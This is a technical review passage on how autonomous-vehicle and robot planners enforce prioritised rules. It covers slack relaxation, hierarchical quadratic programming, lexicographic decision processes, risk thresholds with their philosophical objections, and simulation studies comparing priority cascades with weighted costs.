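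The priority order determines which classes of rules the controller may relax, but the amount depends on weights. The cost adds the weighted squared slack of every relaxed rule to the control effort and the tracking error, so the method does not find the smallest violation of each class in turn. It can also relax a rule unnecessarily. Each program covers only the current moment, so the controller may issue a command that leaves a later step with no solution, which a planner that looked further ahead would have avoided.

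The researchers tried three scenarios with parked vehicles, moving vehicles and pedestrians. In all three, relaxing the minimum speed was enough to make the drive feasible. In the third, the car stopped behind a parked vehicle. This was correct under the priority order, but the researchers thought it might be undesirable, so they relaxed lane keeping and comfort by hand. The car then passed the vehicle, with violation scores of 0.058 for lane keeping and 0.359 for minimum speed on a scale from 0 to 1.

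They also used the method to test trajectories that someone had drawn by hand. A trajectory fails if the method finds a better one.

| Scenario | Violations of the drawn trajectory | Violations of the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimum speed 0.682 | Minimum speed 0.539 |
| 2 | Pedestrian clearance 0.01, moving-vehicle clearance 0.22, lane 0.23 | Lane 0.124, minimum speed 0.111 |
| 3 | Moving-vehicle clearance 0.01, lane 0.025 | Lane 0.028, minimum speed 0.742 |

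All three failed. In the third scenario, a breach of 0.01 on a higher-priority rule outweighed driving far below the minimum speed. The researchers suggest a "provisional pass" for trajectories that lose narrowly. A full pass would also be weak evidence, because it would mean only that this method had found no better trajectory.

### Prioritised intersections and hierarchical quadratic programming

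Arnström and Garofalo give a more exact way to relax constraints. Each constraint allows a set of commands, and a controller normally looks for one in the intersection of all the sets. They replace the ordinary intersection with a "prioritised intersection", which keeps the commands in the first set that violate the second constraint least. For the robot in the corridor, the first set contains speeds up to 0.5 m/s and the second contains speeds of at least 1 m/s. No speed is in both sets, so the prioritised intersection contains only 0.5 m/s, or only 1 m/s if the trolley's constraint has priority.

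Arnström and Garofalo prove three properties:

- The result always lies inside the first set.
- If the two sets overlap, the result is their ordinary intersection.
- The result is empty only if the first set is empty.

The third property requires a smallest violation to exist. Their proof justifies this by the fact that violations cannot be negative, which is not enough for every pair of sets. For example, if the first set contains the points with *x* positive and *xy* ≥ 1, and the second requires *y* ≤ 0, the violation can get arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. The property does hold for the sets that their solver handles, which have flat sides.

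With more than two constraints, the controller combines the first two sets, then combines the result with the third, and so on. At each level it solves a quadratic program to find how far it must loosen the new limits. After the last level, it minimises its ordinary objective within the loosened limits. Weights in this cascade therefore matter only among constraints on the same level.

The solver introduces a small error because it adds a small multiple of the squared command to the squared violation, which makes each solution unique. The result is only approximately optimal, although Arnström and Garofalo state that it stays optimal if the multiple is small enough. For example, if the only requirement is *z* ≥ 1 and the added term is 0.0001*z*², the solution is about 0.0001 below 1. The limit passed to the next level is then loose by that amount.

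Roboticists already used nearly the same formulation under the name hierarchical quadratic programming. Arnström and Garofalo cite a 2014 paper by Escande, Mansard and Wieber that used it to generate motion for humanoid robots. The main difference is that robotics solvers mostly handle prioritised equalities, such as putting a hand at an exact position. Safety rules are usually inequalities, so the solver also has to find which limits the best command reaches.

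The new solver keeps a working list of those limits and adds or removes them until the list is correct. After each change it updates its earlier calculations instead of repeating them, and each level starts from the previous level's list. Arnström and Garofalo compared it with two existing solvers on random problems with ten levels and 50 variables. It was faster than both, and its advantage grew as more of the constraints were inequalities.

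They also simulated a car that moved at constant speed and could only steer. The top level was the mechanical limit on steering angle. The next five levels were limiting tyre slip, staying on the road and avoiding each of three obstacles. The car could not avoid all three obstacles, and changing their order changed which one it gave up avoiding. The controller resolved all six levels and chose a steering command within its 10-millisecond cycle, which the other two solvers could not do. However, it planned only 0.3 seconds ahead, so the test shows that a cascade can be fast but not that such a controller would keep a car safe over a drive.

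### A partial order inside a neural network

All of these controllers need a total order of rules or tiers. *PoSafeNet* (Wong, Xiao and Rus, 2026) builds a partial order into a neural network that controls a robot. The designer supplies the order, and the network learns by imitating an expert controller.

Each barrier condition allows all the commands on one side of a line or plane. If a command is on the wrong side, a short formula moves it to the nearest allowed point. PoSafeNet applies these corrections in order from lowest to highest priority, so the final command always satisfies the top condition. Suppose the network proposes driving straight, the lane condition allows a steering value of at most 1, and the higher-priority obstacle condition requires at least 2. The lane correction changes nothing, and the obstacle correction then moves the value to 2. In the opposite order, the final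 value would be 1 and the car would violate the obstacle condition.

A partial order has several completions, and each gives a different sequence of corrections. PoSafeNet has several output branches, called heads. Each head proposes a command and corrects it in the sequence of one completion. The network then uses one head's command or a weighted average of them all. Wong and colleagues use only a few completions because the number of completions grows quickly.

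The formula always gives a command that meets the last condition in the sequence. But it assumes the command can take any value, so limits on braking and steering could still prevent the robot from carrying it out. For the lower conditions, Wong and colleagues prove that a correction can break another condition only if that condition has lower priority. This result requires that corrections for incomparable conditions never break each other, which holds if they do not push the command in opposing directions.

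This guarantee is weaker than a cascade's. Suppose the top condition requires a steering value of at least 1, and a lower condition requires the car to brake at least as hard as it steers. If the network proposes neither steering nor braking, the lower condition already holds. The top correction then sets steering to 1 and leaves braking at 0, which breaks the lower condition. Setting steering and braking to 1 would have met both conditions, and a cascade would have found that command. The theorem establishes only which condition caused the breach, not that the breach was necessary.

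The requirement also limits which constraints can be left unranked. A rulebook can leave lane keeping and clearance unranked even though they conflict, but Wong and colleagues write that conditions that push in opposing directions must be ordered or combined. They designed their navigation and robot-arm tests to meet the requirement. Their driving test may not meet it, so they treat its safety results as empirical.

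In the navigation test, a wheeled robot had to avoid three obstacles whose conditions were incomparable. PoSafeNet avoided them in all 100 runs. DFBNet, an earlier network that solves a quadratic program, did the same when it used weighted slack. Its runs took an average of 6.57 seconds of computing, compared with 0.28 seconds for PoSafeNet with a single selected head. Without slack, DFBNet's program stayed feasible in only 78% of runs.

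In the arm test, joint limits ranked above obstacle avoidance. PoSafeNet violated neither constraint. BarrierNet, an earlier network, stayed within the joint limits when it used weighted slack but violated the obstacle constraint, with a worst margin of −4.07.

The driving test used camera images in a simulator with two obstacles ahead. Obstacle avoidance ranked above the left and right lane boundaries, which shared the lower tier.

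| Controller | Runs without a collision | Time outside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 15% | 1.9% |
| BarrierNet, all constraints | 0% | 0% |
| ABNet, all constraints | 25% | 6.6% |
| DFBNet, all constraints | 100% | 37.7% |
| PoSafeNet, lane above obstacles | 41% | 0% |
| PoSafeNet, one fixed order | 100% | 32.0% |
| PoSafeNet, selected head | 100% | 36.7% |
| PoSafeNet, average of heads | 100% | 19.9% |

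The clearest comparison is between the fixed order and the version that had the same constraints but ranked the lane above the obstacles. Reversing these two tiers raised the collision rate from zero to 59%.

The benefit of leaving the boundaries unranked is less clear. Selecting a head reduced the worst lane departure from 6.15 to 0.63, but the car spent slightly more time outside the lane than with the fixed order. Averaging the heads cut that time by more than a third. Since the heads can differ only in how they order conditions within a tier, some of the improvement may come from having several network outputs.

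Wong and colleagues also tried four tiers, with obstacles first, then lane boundaries, speed, and staying near the centre of the lane. Heatmaps of the resulting drives show the cars moving more slowly and staying closer to the centre while still avoiding the obstacles. Wong and colleagues give no collision rates or violation scores for this version, so the test illustrates how designers can add lower preferences but does not measure how these affect performance on the upper tiers.

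### Lexicographic decision processes

Unlike corrections made at each instant, Markov decision processes account for the long-term effects of a command and for chance. In such a process, an action moves the system to a new state with known probabilities and earns a reward. A policy chooses an action for each state, and its value is the expected total of future rewards, usually with the reward at each step counting slightly less than the one before.

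Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, give a Markov decision process several reward functions in order of priority, with a slack for each. The order can depend on the state. In their example of a semi-autonomous car, a tired driver prefers roads on which the car can drive itself, with no slack, while an alert driver puts travel time first. Fixed weights cannot reproduce every such policy. Wray and colleagues construct a case in which one part of the process needs a weight below one third on the first goal, which conflicts with what another part needs. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, study a similar setting in which the rewards, as well as their order, can change with the context.

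The algorithm solves the process for the first goal, then keeps only the actions in each state that come within a small allowance of the best. It optimises the second goal using those actions, and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step counts for 0.9 as much as the previous one, so an allowance of 1 per step can reduce the total value by at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Wray and colleagues therefore set the allowance to the total slack multiplied by 1 minus the discount factor, which guarantees that the loss on a goal stays within its slack. A developer who allowed the full slack of 10 at every step could lose up to 100.

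The smaller allowance can rule out choices that would help the lower goals. Suppose a detour would worsen the first goal by 5. This is within the total slack of 10 but exceeds the allowance of 1 per step, so the algorithm rejects the detour no matter how much it would improve the second goal. In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein cite a 2015 result by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein that policies found this way can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

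Pineda and colleagues' solution applies the slack to the whole course of events instead of to each step. The planner runs a cascade over whole policies and lets each expected total exceed its lowest value by at most the slack. Miura and colleagues made this faster by searching only the relevant part of the state space.

The best policy may then have to choose at random. Miura and colleagues give an example with two routes, one with costs of 0 and 1 and the other with costs of 1 and 0. If the first cost has priority and a slack of 0.3, the best policy takes the second route 30% of the time. Its expected costs are 0.3 and 0.7, while a policy that always takes the same route must take the first, with costs of 0 and 1. Slack on an expected cost limits only the average. If the first cost counted collisions, the random policy would cause one in 30% of its runs, so such slack suits travel time better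 than safety.

Rules that count only the worst moment need a further change, so *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) adds the worst cost so far to the state. Two routes that reach the same place with different worst breaches then end in different states, so the planner does not discard one too early, as the graph search in the previous section could.

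### Learning a policy from experience

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error when the probabilities are unknown. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Skalse and colleagues, also uses a cascade over policies, with a tolerance for each reward. Each tolerance applies to the value of a whole policy, so it does not accumulate from step to step.

Neural network training usually cannot search all policies, so Skalse and colleagues also define a local version, which compares a policy only with others that have similar parameters. Training can then end with a policy that performs poorly on the top goal, as can happen in a cascade that uses a local solver.

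Later work found practical limits in these methods. According to *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, the approach of Skalse and colleagues needs very small tolerances and cannot treat all values above a threshold as equally good. A designer might want such a threshold for clearance, since an extra metre has little value once the car is far away. *LPPG-RL* (2025) adds that action-filtering methods must list every action, which rules out continuous steering and braking. The alternatives need thresholds that developers must retune whenever the reward scale changes.

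*LPPG-RL* avoids both problems by adjusting the direction in which each training step changes the policy. It computes the change that would improve a lower-priority goal, then projects it onto the changes that respect the higher-priority ones, much as PoSafeNet projects a command. LPPG-RL applies the priority order only during training, whereas PoSafeNet also corrects every command afterward. A policy that only learned its priorities can still break the top rule in a situation it did not meet often enough in training.

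## Uncertainty, risk thresholds and priorities that are too strict

Most of the methods described so far rank plans as though the planner knew how events would unfold. A real planner has only probabilities, which leads to the main objection to strict priority. Driving always carries some chance of a collision, and staying parked almost always carries less. If avoiding collisions outranks everything else, any reduction in that chance outranks the purpose of the trip, so the best-ranked plan is almost always to stay parked.

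### The same problem in moral philosophy

Some moral theories forbid certain acts whatever good they would do. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked how such a theory should treat an act that only might be of the forbidden kind. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended the question to every theory in which one kind of reason always outweighs another, and considered three answers:

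- The ban applies whenever the probability of a breach is above zero. Almost every act has some such probability, so the theory forbids almost everything. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, calls this the "Paralysis Problem".
- The ban applies only when a breach is certain. Almost nothing is certain, so the ban hardly ever applies.
- The ban applies once the probability passes a limit.

Several risks that are each below a limit can add up to one above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with an example from Smith and Jackson. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop them only by shooting them. The marksman may kill murderers but never innocent people, and either skier might be innocent because they are unaware of the danger. If the limit is 10% and each skier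 has a 6% chance of being innocent, the marksman may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 11.64%, so the marksman may not shoot both.

Applying the limit separately to each possible victim doesn't solve the problem. Huemer points out that a 10% limit would forbid a soldier to shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian, but would allow the soldier to destroy one of ten cities picked at random, because each inhabitant of the ten cities would face a risk of only 10%.

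Huemer proposes giving up strict priority. If a breach that is certain to happen has a finite weight *W*, a breach with probability *p* has the weight *p* × *W*. This amounts to a weighted sum of expected violations. If a collision counts as much as a million minutes of delay, a one in ten million chance of a collision counts as much as six seconds of delay, and the car sets off.

Weights can preserve a ban on breaches that are sure to happen. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, while the value of saving lives never exceeds 100, however many people are saved. No number of lives saved then justifies an act that is sure to kill an innocent person, but enough lives can justify a risk of up to 10% of doing so. A weighted planner gets the same effect by capping the scores of its lower-priority rules.

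Some philosophers still defend strict priority. Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that it can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, develops this defence by letting people ignore outcomes whose probability is below a minimum. Without such a minimum, strict priority would forbid a short drive to buy a friend headache pills, because the drive carries a tiny chance of a fatal accident.

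But this repair depends on how people count outcomes. In a version of Smith's example, ten pills in a pile of 100 million are poisoned, and outcomes with a probability below 2 in 100 million are ignored. If poisoning counts as one outcome, its probability is 10 in 100 million, so it is considered. If each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 100 million, so all ten are ignored. Smith proposes ignoring outcomes based on how abnormal they would be instead of how improbable they are.

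### A tolerance that creates cycles

Engineers might try to soften the top rule by ignoring small differences on it. Suppose a planner treats two scores on the top rule as tied if they are within 1 of each other, and lets the second rule decide between them. It has three plans:

| Plan | Top rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 |
| C | 1.2 | 0 |

A and B tie on the top rule, so a lower rule decides, and B is better than A. B and C also tie on the top rule, and C is better than B. But A and C differ by 1.2 on the top rule, so that rule decides, and A is better than C. Whichever plan the car picks, another is better. This cycle arises because plans tie when they are within 1 of each other, and that relation is not transitive.

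A cascade with a slack of 1 avoids the cycle by comparing every plan with the best one available on the top rule. It keeps A and B and chooses B. But its choice also depends on plans it doesn't choose. If a new obstacle rules out A, the lowest score on the top rule becomes 0.6, so C comes within the slack. The car then switches from B to C, which breaks the top rule twice as badly, even though B is still available.

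Comparing each plan with a fixed threshold solves both problems. With a threshold of 1 on the top rule, plans A, B and C exceed it by 0, 0 and 0.2. A and B tie exactly, B wins on the second rule, and C comes last. Removing A doesn't change how B and C compare.

This method can't produce a cycle, because each plan's excess is a number that doesn't depend on the other plans. The excess is therefore a violation score, so the earlier proof that a rulebook's ranking is transitive applies.

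### Turning uncertain outcomes into one score

Under uncertainty, a plan has many possible violations of the same rule, each with its own probability. A risk measure turns them into one number. Suppose plan P violates a rule by 0 with a probability of 90%, by 10 with 8% and by 100 with 2%. Plan Q violates it by 0 with 88% and by 30 with 12%. Four common measures are:

- **Expected value:** the average violation, weighted by probability. For P it is 0.08 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.8.
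- **Worst case:** the largest possible violation, which is 100 for P.
- **Value at risk at 95%:** the smallest number that the violation stays at or below with a probability of at least 95%. For P it is 10.
- **Conditional value at risk at 95%:** the average violation in the worst 5% of cases. For P, these are the 2% with a violation of 100 and another 3% with a violation of 10, which gives an average of 46.

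| Measure | Plan P | Plan Q | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 2.8 | 3.6 | P |
| Worst case | 100 | 30 | Q |
| Value at risk, 95% | 10 | 30 | P |
| Conditional value at risk, 95% | 46 | 30 | Q |

Value at risk does not measure how bad the rarest outcomes are. If P's largest violation were 1,000 instead of 100, its value at risk would still be 10, but its conditional value at risk would rise to 406.

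Value at risk can also miss risks that add up, like those from the two skiers. If each of two independent hazards has a 4% chance of causing a violation of 100, the value at risk at 95% is zero for each. For both together it is 100, because the chance that at least one occurs is 7.84%. The conditional value at risk of combined hazards never exceeds the sum of their separate values. Here it is 80 for each hazard and about 103 for both together.

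In the risk-aware rulebooks that Wongpiromsarn introduced in March 2026, every rule has its own risk measure and threshold. A plan's score on a rule is its excess risk, the amount by which its measured risk exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. The priorities between the rules don't change.

Each measure uses the whole distribution of violations, so dividing one scenario into ten smaller ones does not change its value. This avoids the problem with Smith's pills. But if a designer divides one collision rule into ten, one for each kind of road user, and gives each a limit of 0.1%, the total chance of a collision can reach almost 1%.

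### Four ways to pass a group of pedestrians

In Wongpiromsarn's example of a car approaching pedestrians, some of whom step out only if it brakes, the car has four options.

| Option | Chance that someone steps out | Squared impact speed if so | Lane departure (m) | Traffic-flow violation | Comfort violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
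| Brake hard | 2% | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Move over | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Avoiding pedestrians outranks lane keeping, which outranks both traffic flow and comfort. Those last two are incomparable. If the lane threshold is below 1 metre and the traffic-flow and comfort thresholds are zero, the best option depends on the settings for the pedestrian rule:

| Measure for the pedestrian rule | Threshold | Best option |
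|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, 99.9% | 0 | Keep speed |
| Value at risk, above 99.9% | 0 | Brake hard |
| Expected value | 0 | Brake hard |
| Worst case | 200 | Slow gently |

The two settings that lead to hard braking are examples of the paralysis objection in driving. A car that must keep the chance of hitting someone below one in a thousand stops abruptly for every group of people on the pavement.

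If the lane threshold is 1 metre or more, moving over has no excess risk on any rule, so it is always among the best options. This result depends on the example having no rule about oncoming traffic. Wongpiromsarn based the example on an incident in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

Wongpiromsarn concludes that no option is best under every setting. Wongpiromsarn thinks the method would be most useful when several planners each propose a few trajectories and the rulebook is used to choose among them. Existing algorithms that search for a trajectory under a rulebook can handle only expected values, and only violations that add up along the route.

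### Searching with certified bounds

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, which followed in September 2026, describes a tier-by-tier search that works with any of these measures. Each candidate policy is a list of numbers that determines how the car moves. The algorithm requires only that the risk functions can be evaluated for any policy and are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the risk changes by at most a known amount, *L*, per unit of distance between policies.

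In a made-up example, a policy is the number of seconds, from 0 to 8, that a car waits before merging. The threshold is 3 and *L* is 2. The algorithm divides the policies into boxes, which here are intervals, and evaluates the risk at the centre of each. The risk elsewhere in a box differs from that value by at most *L* times the distance from the centre to the edge.

| Box (s) | Risk at centre | Possible range | What the algorithm does |
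|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 5 | 0 to 13 | Splits it |
| 0 to 4 | 9 | 5 to 13 | Discards it |
| 4 to 8 | 2.5 | 0 to 6.5 | Splits it |
| 4 to 6 | 4 | 2 to 6 | Splits it if time allows |
| 6 to 8 | 1 | 0 to 3 | Keeps all of it |

Waiting 6 seconds, at the centre of the third box, has a risk of 2.5, which is within the threshold. Every policy in the box from 0 to 4 exceeds the threshold, so the algorithm can discard the whole box after one evaluation.

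When no policy meets the threshold, the algorithm looks for the policy with the lowest excess risk instead. It discards every box whose lowest possible excess is above that of the best policy found so far. When the time for a tier runs out, it keeps only policies that do at least as well as the best one found and moves on to the next tier.

The search also returns a certified gap for each tier, which is the difference between the excess of the best policy found and the lowest excess that any remaining box could contain. The gaps are valid no matter when the search stops. They shrink to zero with more time if the set of policies consists of boxes and the search samples it densely enough.

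The surviving set contains the exact lexicographic solution after the first tier, but later tiers can discard it, contrary to the paper's claim that the set always contains it. Suppose the search ends the first tier with a best excess of 0.1 although 0 was achievable. A policy with excesses of (0.1, 0) then survives alongside the true optimum, (0, 5), and the second tier can discard the optimum. The gap for the first tier still covers the 0.1, so an unfinished search behaves like a cascade with slack.

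Definition 3 in the paper, which states when one policy is at least as good as another, also has a misprint. The second comparison should use scores on the higher-priority rule *j*, but it repeats rule *i*. As printed, the definition requires a policy to score both worse and better on the same rule.

### The highway merge

The paper tests the algorithm on a simulated merge between two vehicles, one 45 metres ahead of the car and one 35 metres behind. All three start at about 15 m/s, and the car has five seconds to complete the merge. Eight numbers define the car's path. For the first three tiers, the risk is the conditional value at risk over 200 simulated scenarios, in which the other drivers respond promptly, late, weakly or not at all.

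| Tier | Threshold | Excess at start | Excess at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in a collision | 0.015 m | 0 | 0 |
| Braking by the vehicle behind | 2.75 m/s² | 0.28 | 0 |
| Shortfall from a three-second gap | 2.0 s | 0 | 0 |
| Discomfort | 0 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

The final policy satisfies the first three tiers and is more comfortable than the initial policy. This is a modest test, because the starting path was a smooth curve that ignored the other vehicles.

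The search found its final policy within 22 milliseconds, under a 50-millisecond budget that would allow 20 plans a second. But the budget excludes the risk simulations. Each run needed about 370 risk evaluations, and each evaluation that involved other vehicles simulated 200 merges. According to the paper, a neural network usually replaces the simulator in practice.

The certificate in this test is weaker than the theorem's guarantee because the paper had to estimate *L*. It sampled pairs of policies and took the steepest change in violation between any pair. The true maximum could be steeper, so the paper multiplied the results by a safety factor. If *L* is still too small, the algorithm can discard a box that contains a better policy and report a gap that is too narrow. In the waiting example, if *L* were really 4 instead of 2, the risk between 0 and 4 seconds could be as low as 1, and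 discarding that box would be a mistake.

This uncertainty affects only the comfort tier. The algorithm evaluated the final policy directly and found zero excess on the first three tiers, which can't be improved. Another policy that satisfies those tiers might be more comfortable. The bounds are probably loose, since halving every side of an eight-dimensional box once produces 256 smaller boxes.

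The certificates also don't account for sampling error. A one-in-a-thousand event, such as a pedestrian stepping out in front of a car that keeps its speed, would be missing from about 82% of random samples of 200 scenarios.

### What thresholds cost

A threshold makes behaviour change sharply at the limit. If the limit for the car approaching the pedestrians is a 0.1% chance of hitting someone, the car keeps its speed when the estimated risk is 0.1% and brakes hard when it is 0.101%. Estimates fluctuate from one planning step to the next, so the car could alternate between braking and keeping its speed. A weighted planner also switches between options, but only where their total penalties are nearly equal, so the choice matters less.

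Above the risk threshold, priority is as strict as before. If every plan that moves the car exceeds the threshold and staying still does not, the car is again unable to move.

All collision risks below the threshold rank equally under the rule. Wongpiromsarn intends this, because it stops the planner from sacrificing every lower rule for tiny safety gains. But two plans that differ only in their chance of a collision, say 0% and 0.09%, also tie. Lee-Stronach's basic requirement is that when two acts are otherwise equally good, only the less wrongful one is permissible. Designers can meet this requirement by adding a rule at the bottom of the order that measures collision risk without a threshold. They could also repeat the collision rule at several ranks, with a limit of 0.1% at the top and 0.01% below traffic law, which would approximate a graded trade-off.

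Someone must also justify the risk threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the complaint that no principle favours a limit of 0.1% over 0.2% or 0.01%. A threshold can hide substantial violations. In the merge test, a policy could hit another vehicle with an overlap of 15 cm in one of the 200 scenarios and still have an excess of zero on collisions, provided it hit none in the other 199. The threshold for the three-second rule allows an average gap of one second in the worst tenth of cases.

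A risk limit also has to specify what it covers, such as one encounter, one trip or one year of driving by a whole fleet. A car with a 0.1% chance of hitting someone each time it passes a group of pedestrians has a 63% chance of hitting at least one person over 1,000 such encounters. A regulator who cares about the yearly total would have to convert it into a limit for each manoeuvre, because a planner that looks five seconds ahead can't apply a yearly limit directly.

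Weights need justifying too, since someone also has to choose *W*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a test from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that could apply to either method. Under this test, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A regulator would then have to show that pedestrians benefit from the cars that endanger them, for instance because those cars replace more dangerous drivers.

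## Driving simulations that compare priority orders with weights

Few of the tests described so far compared a priority order with well-chosen weights. A fair test runs the same planner in the same situations and changes only how it combines the rules. Hajieghrary and colleagues at Torc Robotics ran such a test in August 2026 to check their theory of which weights reproduce a priority order.

### Five versions of one planner

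The simulations used nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded road scenes in which other vehicles react to the simulated car. The rulebook had 25 rules, of which 13 affected the controller. A separate program monitored nine others, and three were inactive placeholders. The planner sorted its 13 rules into safety, legal and comfort tiers and treated keeping to the desired speed as a performance goal below all three. It planned three seconds ahead and replanned every 0.1 seconds of simulated time.

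The planner uses a linear approximation of the car's motion around the current plan, and it can repeat the approximation around the improved plan. The five versions differed in this step, in the form of the penalty, and in how they set priorities:

| Version | Weights (safety, legal, comfort) | Penalty | Approximations per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat baseline | one tier, no priorities | not stated | not stated |
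| Heuristic weights | 1,000, 100, 10 | hinge | 1 |
| Repeated approximation | 1,000, 100, 10 | hinge | up to 3 |
| Squared hinge | 10,000, 1,000, 100 | squared hinge | 1 |
| Cascade | none between tiers | hinge | not stated |

Each version drove 16 types of scenario with five random seeds for the traffic, for a total of 400 runs across all versions. A program that shared no rule code with the planner added up the violations at each priority level, and these levels divided the rules more finely than the three tiers did. Two versions were compared in each scenario by their median violations over the five seeds, starting at the top level. The winner was the version with the lower median at the first level where the two differed by more than a set tolerance.

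| Version | Wins against flat baseline | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Heuristic weights | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| Squared hinge | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Repeated approximation | 5 | 2 | 9 |

If wins and losses were equally likely, a planner would win at least 12 of 16 scenarios 3.8% of the time and at least 11 10.5% of the time. The cascade's result is therefore significant at the usual 5% level and the result for the heuristic weights is not, although the two results differ by only one scenario.

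Seven of the cascade's 12 wins came from overlapping less with other vehicles, measured as the area of overlap multiplied by its duration. The flat baseline had overlaps in seven scenarios. The cascade removed the overlap in six of them and cut it from 1.245 to 0.074 square-metre seconds in the seventh, but caused a small overlap in another scenario. The heuristic weights left overlaps in eight scenarios, including one of 9.52 square-metre seconds when the car followed a slow vehicle, compared with 1.245 for the baseline. Neither the cascade nor the heuristic weights broke the rules at the highest level, which protects pedestrians and cyclists.

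The cascade's comfort violations were a median of 596% higher than the baseline's, or about seven times as large, and passengers would have noticed. Both the priority order and the scoring allow this, because comfort counts only when two versions are nearly tied on everything ranked above it. The score follows the same kind of order that the cascade enforces, so it shows that the cascade did what its designers intended, but not that passengers or regulators would prefer the result.

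The number of wins is also a fragile measure. A direct comparison of one approximation per step with up to three showed no detectable difference at any level, yet this change cut the wins against the flat baseline from 11 to five. The gap between 12 and 11 is therefore very little evidence of whether the cascade drives better than the heuristic weights.

Replacing the hinge penalty with a squared hinge raised comfort violations by an average of 0.58 (95% interval 0.20 to 1.04). It had no detectable effect on violations at the safety levels, although in theory a squared hinge lets a planner slightly exceed any limit when doing so improves the rest of its objective. Average violations at the main legal level fell, but the interval ranged from a large fall to a small rise.

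### Calibrating weights from a single moment

The heuristic weights were round numbers not derived from the driving problem. In a second experiment, Hajieghrary and colleagues calculated the weights. For each type of scenario, they ran the cascade on one moment from recordings kept out of the driving tests. They then took the region of weights between 1 and 100 million that gave the same plan as the cascade, and used the centre of the largest ball inside it. This worked for 11 of the 14 types they examined.

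In nine of the 11, the weights were close to equal. Three had a ratio of 1:1:1 and six had a ratio of about 2:1:1, compared with 100:10:1 for the heuristic weights. The researchers conclude that priority doesn't depend on making each weight much larger than the next. Four of their results show why this needs some care:

| Scenario type | Safety | Legal | Comfort | Radius of ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
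| Changing lane to the left | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| Near a long vehicle | 316 | 156 | 156 | 155 |
| Following a slow vehicle | 99.4 million | 592,000 | 592,000 | 592,000 |
| Changing lane | 99.9 million | 66,500 | 66,500 | 66,500 |

In the first row, the ball fills the whole permitted range, so its centre is the middle of that range. In the second, the legal and comfort weights are both 156 because the ball touches the lower limit of 1 for both weights. The same is true of the other eligible types. The equal weights therefore come partly from giving every tier the same permitted range. The researchers varied the range and the ratios barely changed, but each range they tried was the same for all three tiers, so this check could not have revealed the problem. The calibration does show that near-equal weights were sufficient at those moments.

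### Why the weights soon stopped working

The researchers calculated weights that provably reproduce the cascade's plan at one step, then checked how long those weights remained valid as the car's situation changed. They sampled each type of scenario every 2.5 seconds and found no weights that worked at all the sampled moments of any episode. Weights calculated at one moment were valid at another in 85 of 219 pairs.

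They then recorded every step of one drive behind a slow vehicle, with steps 0.1 seconds apart. Of the 144 usable steps, 83 had a certificate. Only 9 of 82 certificates were still valid at the next step, and none lasted longer than 0.3 seconds.

The likely cause is that different rules become relevant as the car moves. The weights that work depend on the set of limits that the best plan exceeds or just meets, and this set changed in 140 of the 143 pairs of consecutive recordings. With the parked van, for example, the clearance weight has to rise if giving up clearance starts to save more distance over the line. In the two types of scenario where the set stayed the same, the weights remained valid at every sampled moment.

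These findings don't rule out fixed weights that work for a whole drive. Each step's problem has linear limits and hinge penalties, so in exact arithmetic, weights far enough apart always reproduce the cascade. For a finite number of steps, a designer could use the largest separation any step needs. Such weights might lie above 100 million, or small numerical errors in the cascade's own solutions might hide them. Weights that large would cause the rounding problems described earlier. Near-equal weights may have failed so quickly partly because they have little separation to spare when a conflict becomes sharper.

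### A weighted planner with the cascade as a backup

Because the weights kept becoming invalid, the researchers built a planner that tries to detect when this happens. It first solves the weighted problem and records which tiers the resulting plan satisfies. If these differ from the tiers satisfied at calibration, the planner runs the cascade instead.

The check is quick but unreliable. In 148 test pairs, it detected 55% of the cases where the weights had become invalid and raised a false alarm in 17% of those where they were still valid. It caught all 16 failures in left lane changes but none of the 16 behind a slow vehicle.

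The researchers ran four versions on the 11 eligible scenario types, again with five seeds each. They had changed how the planner capped its speed, so these results cannot be compared with those of the first experiment.

| Version | Wins, ties and losses against the cascade | Median time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated weights | 8, 0, 3 | 1.14 s |
| Calibrated weights with monitor | 9, 1, 1 | 6.10 s |
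| Cascade | | 10.85 s |

The monitored planner did better than the cascade in nine of 11 scenarios, using a score that follows the priority order. The probability of a result at least this lopsided by chance is 2.15%. The researchers call the result exploratory because this was one of three such comparisons, which lowers the significance threshold to about 1.7%, and because they had planned to test how often the monitor would call the cascade, not which planner would do better. Verdicts for individual seeds agreed with the overall verdict in only 35 of 53 cases.

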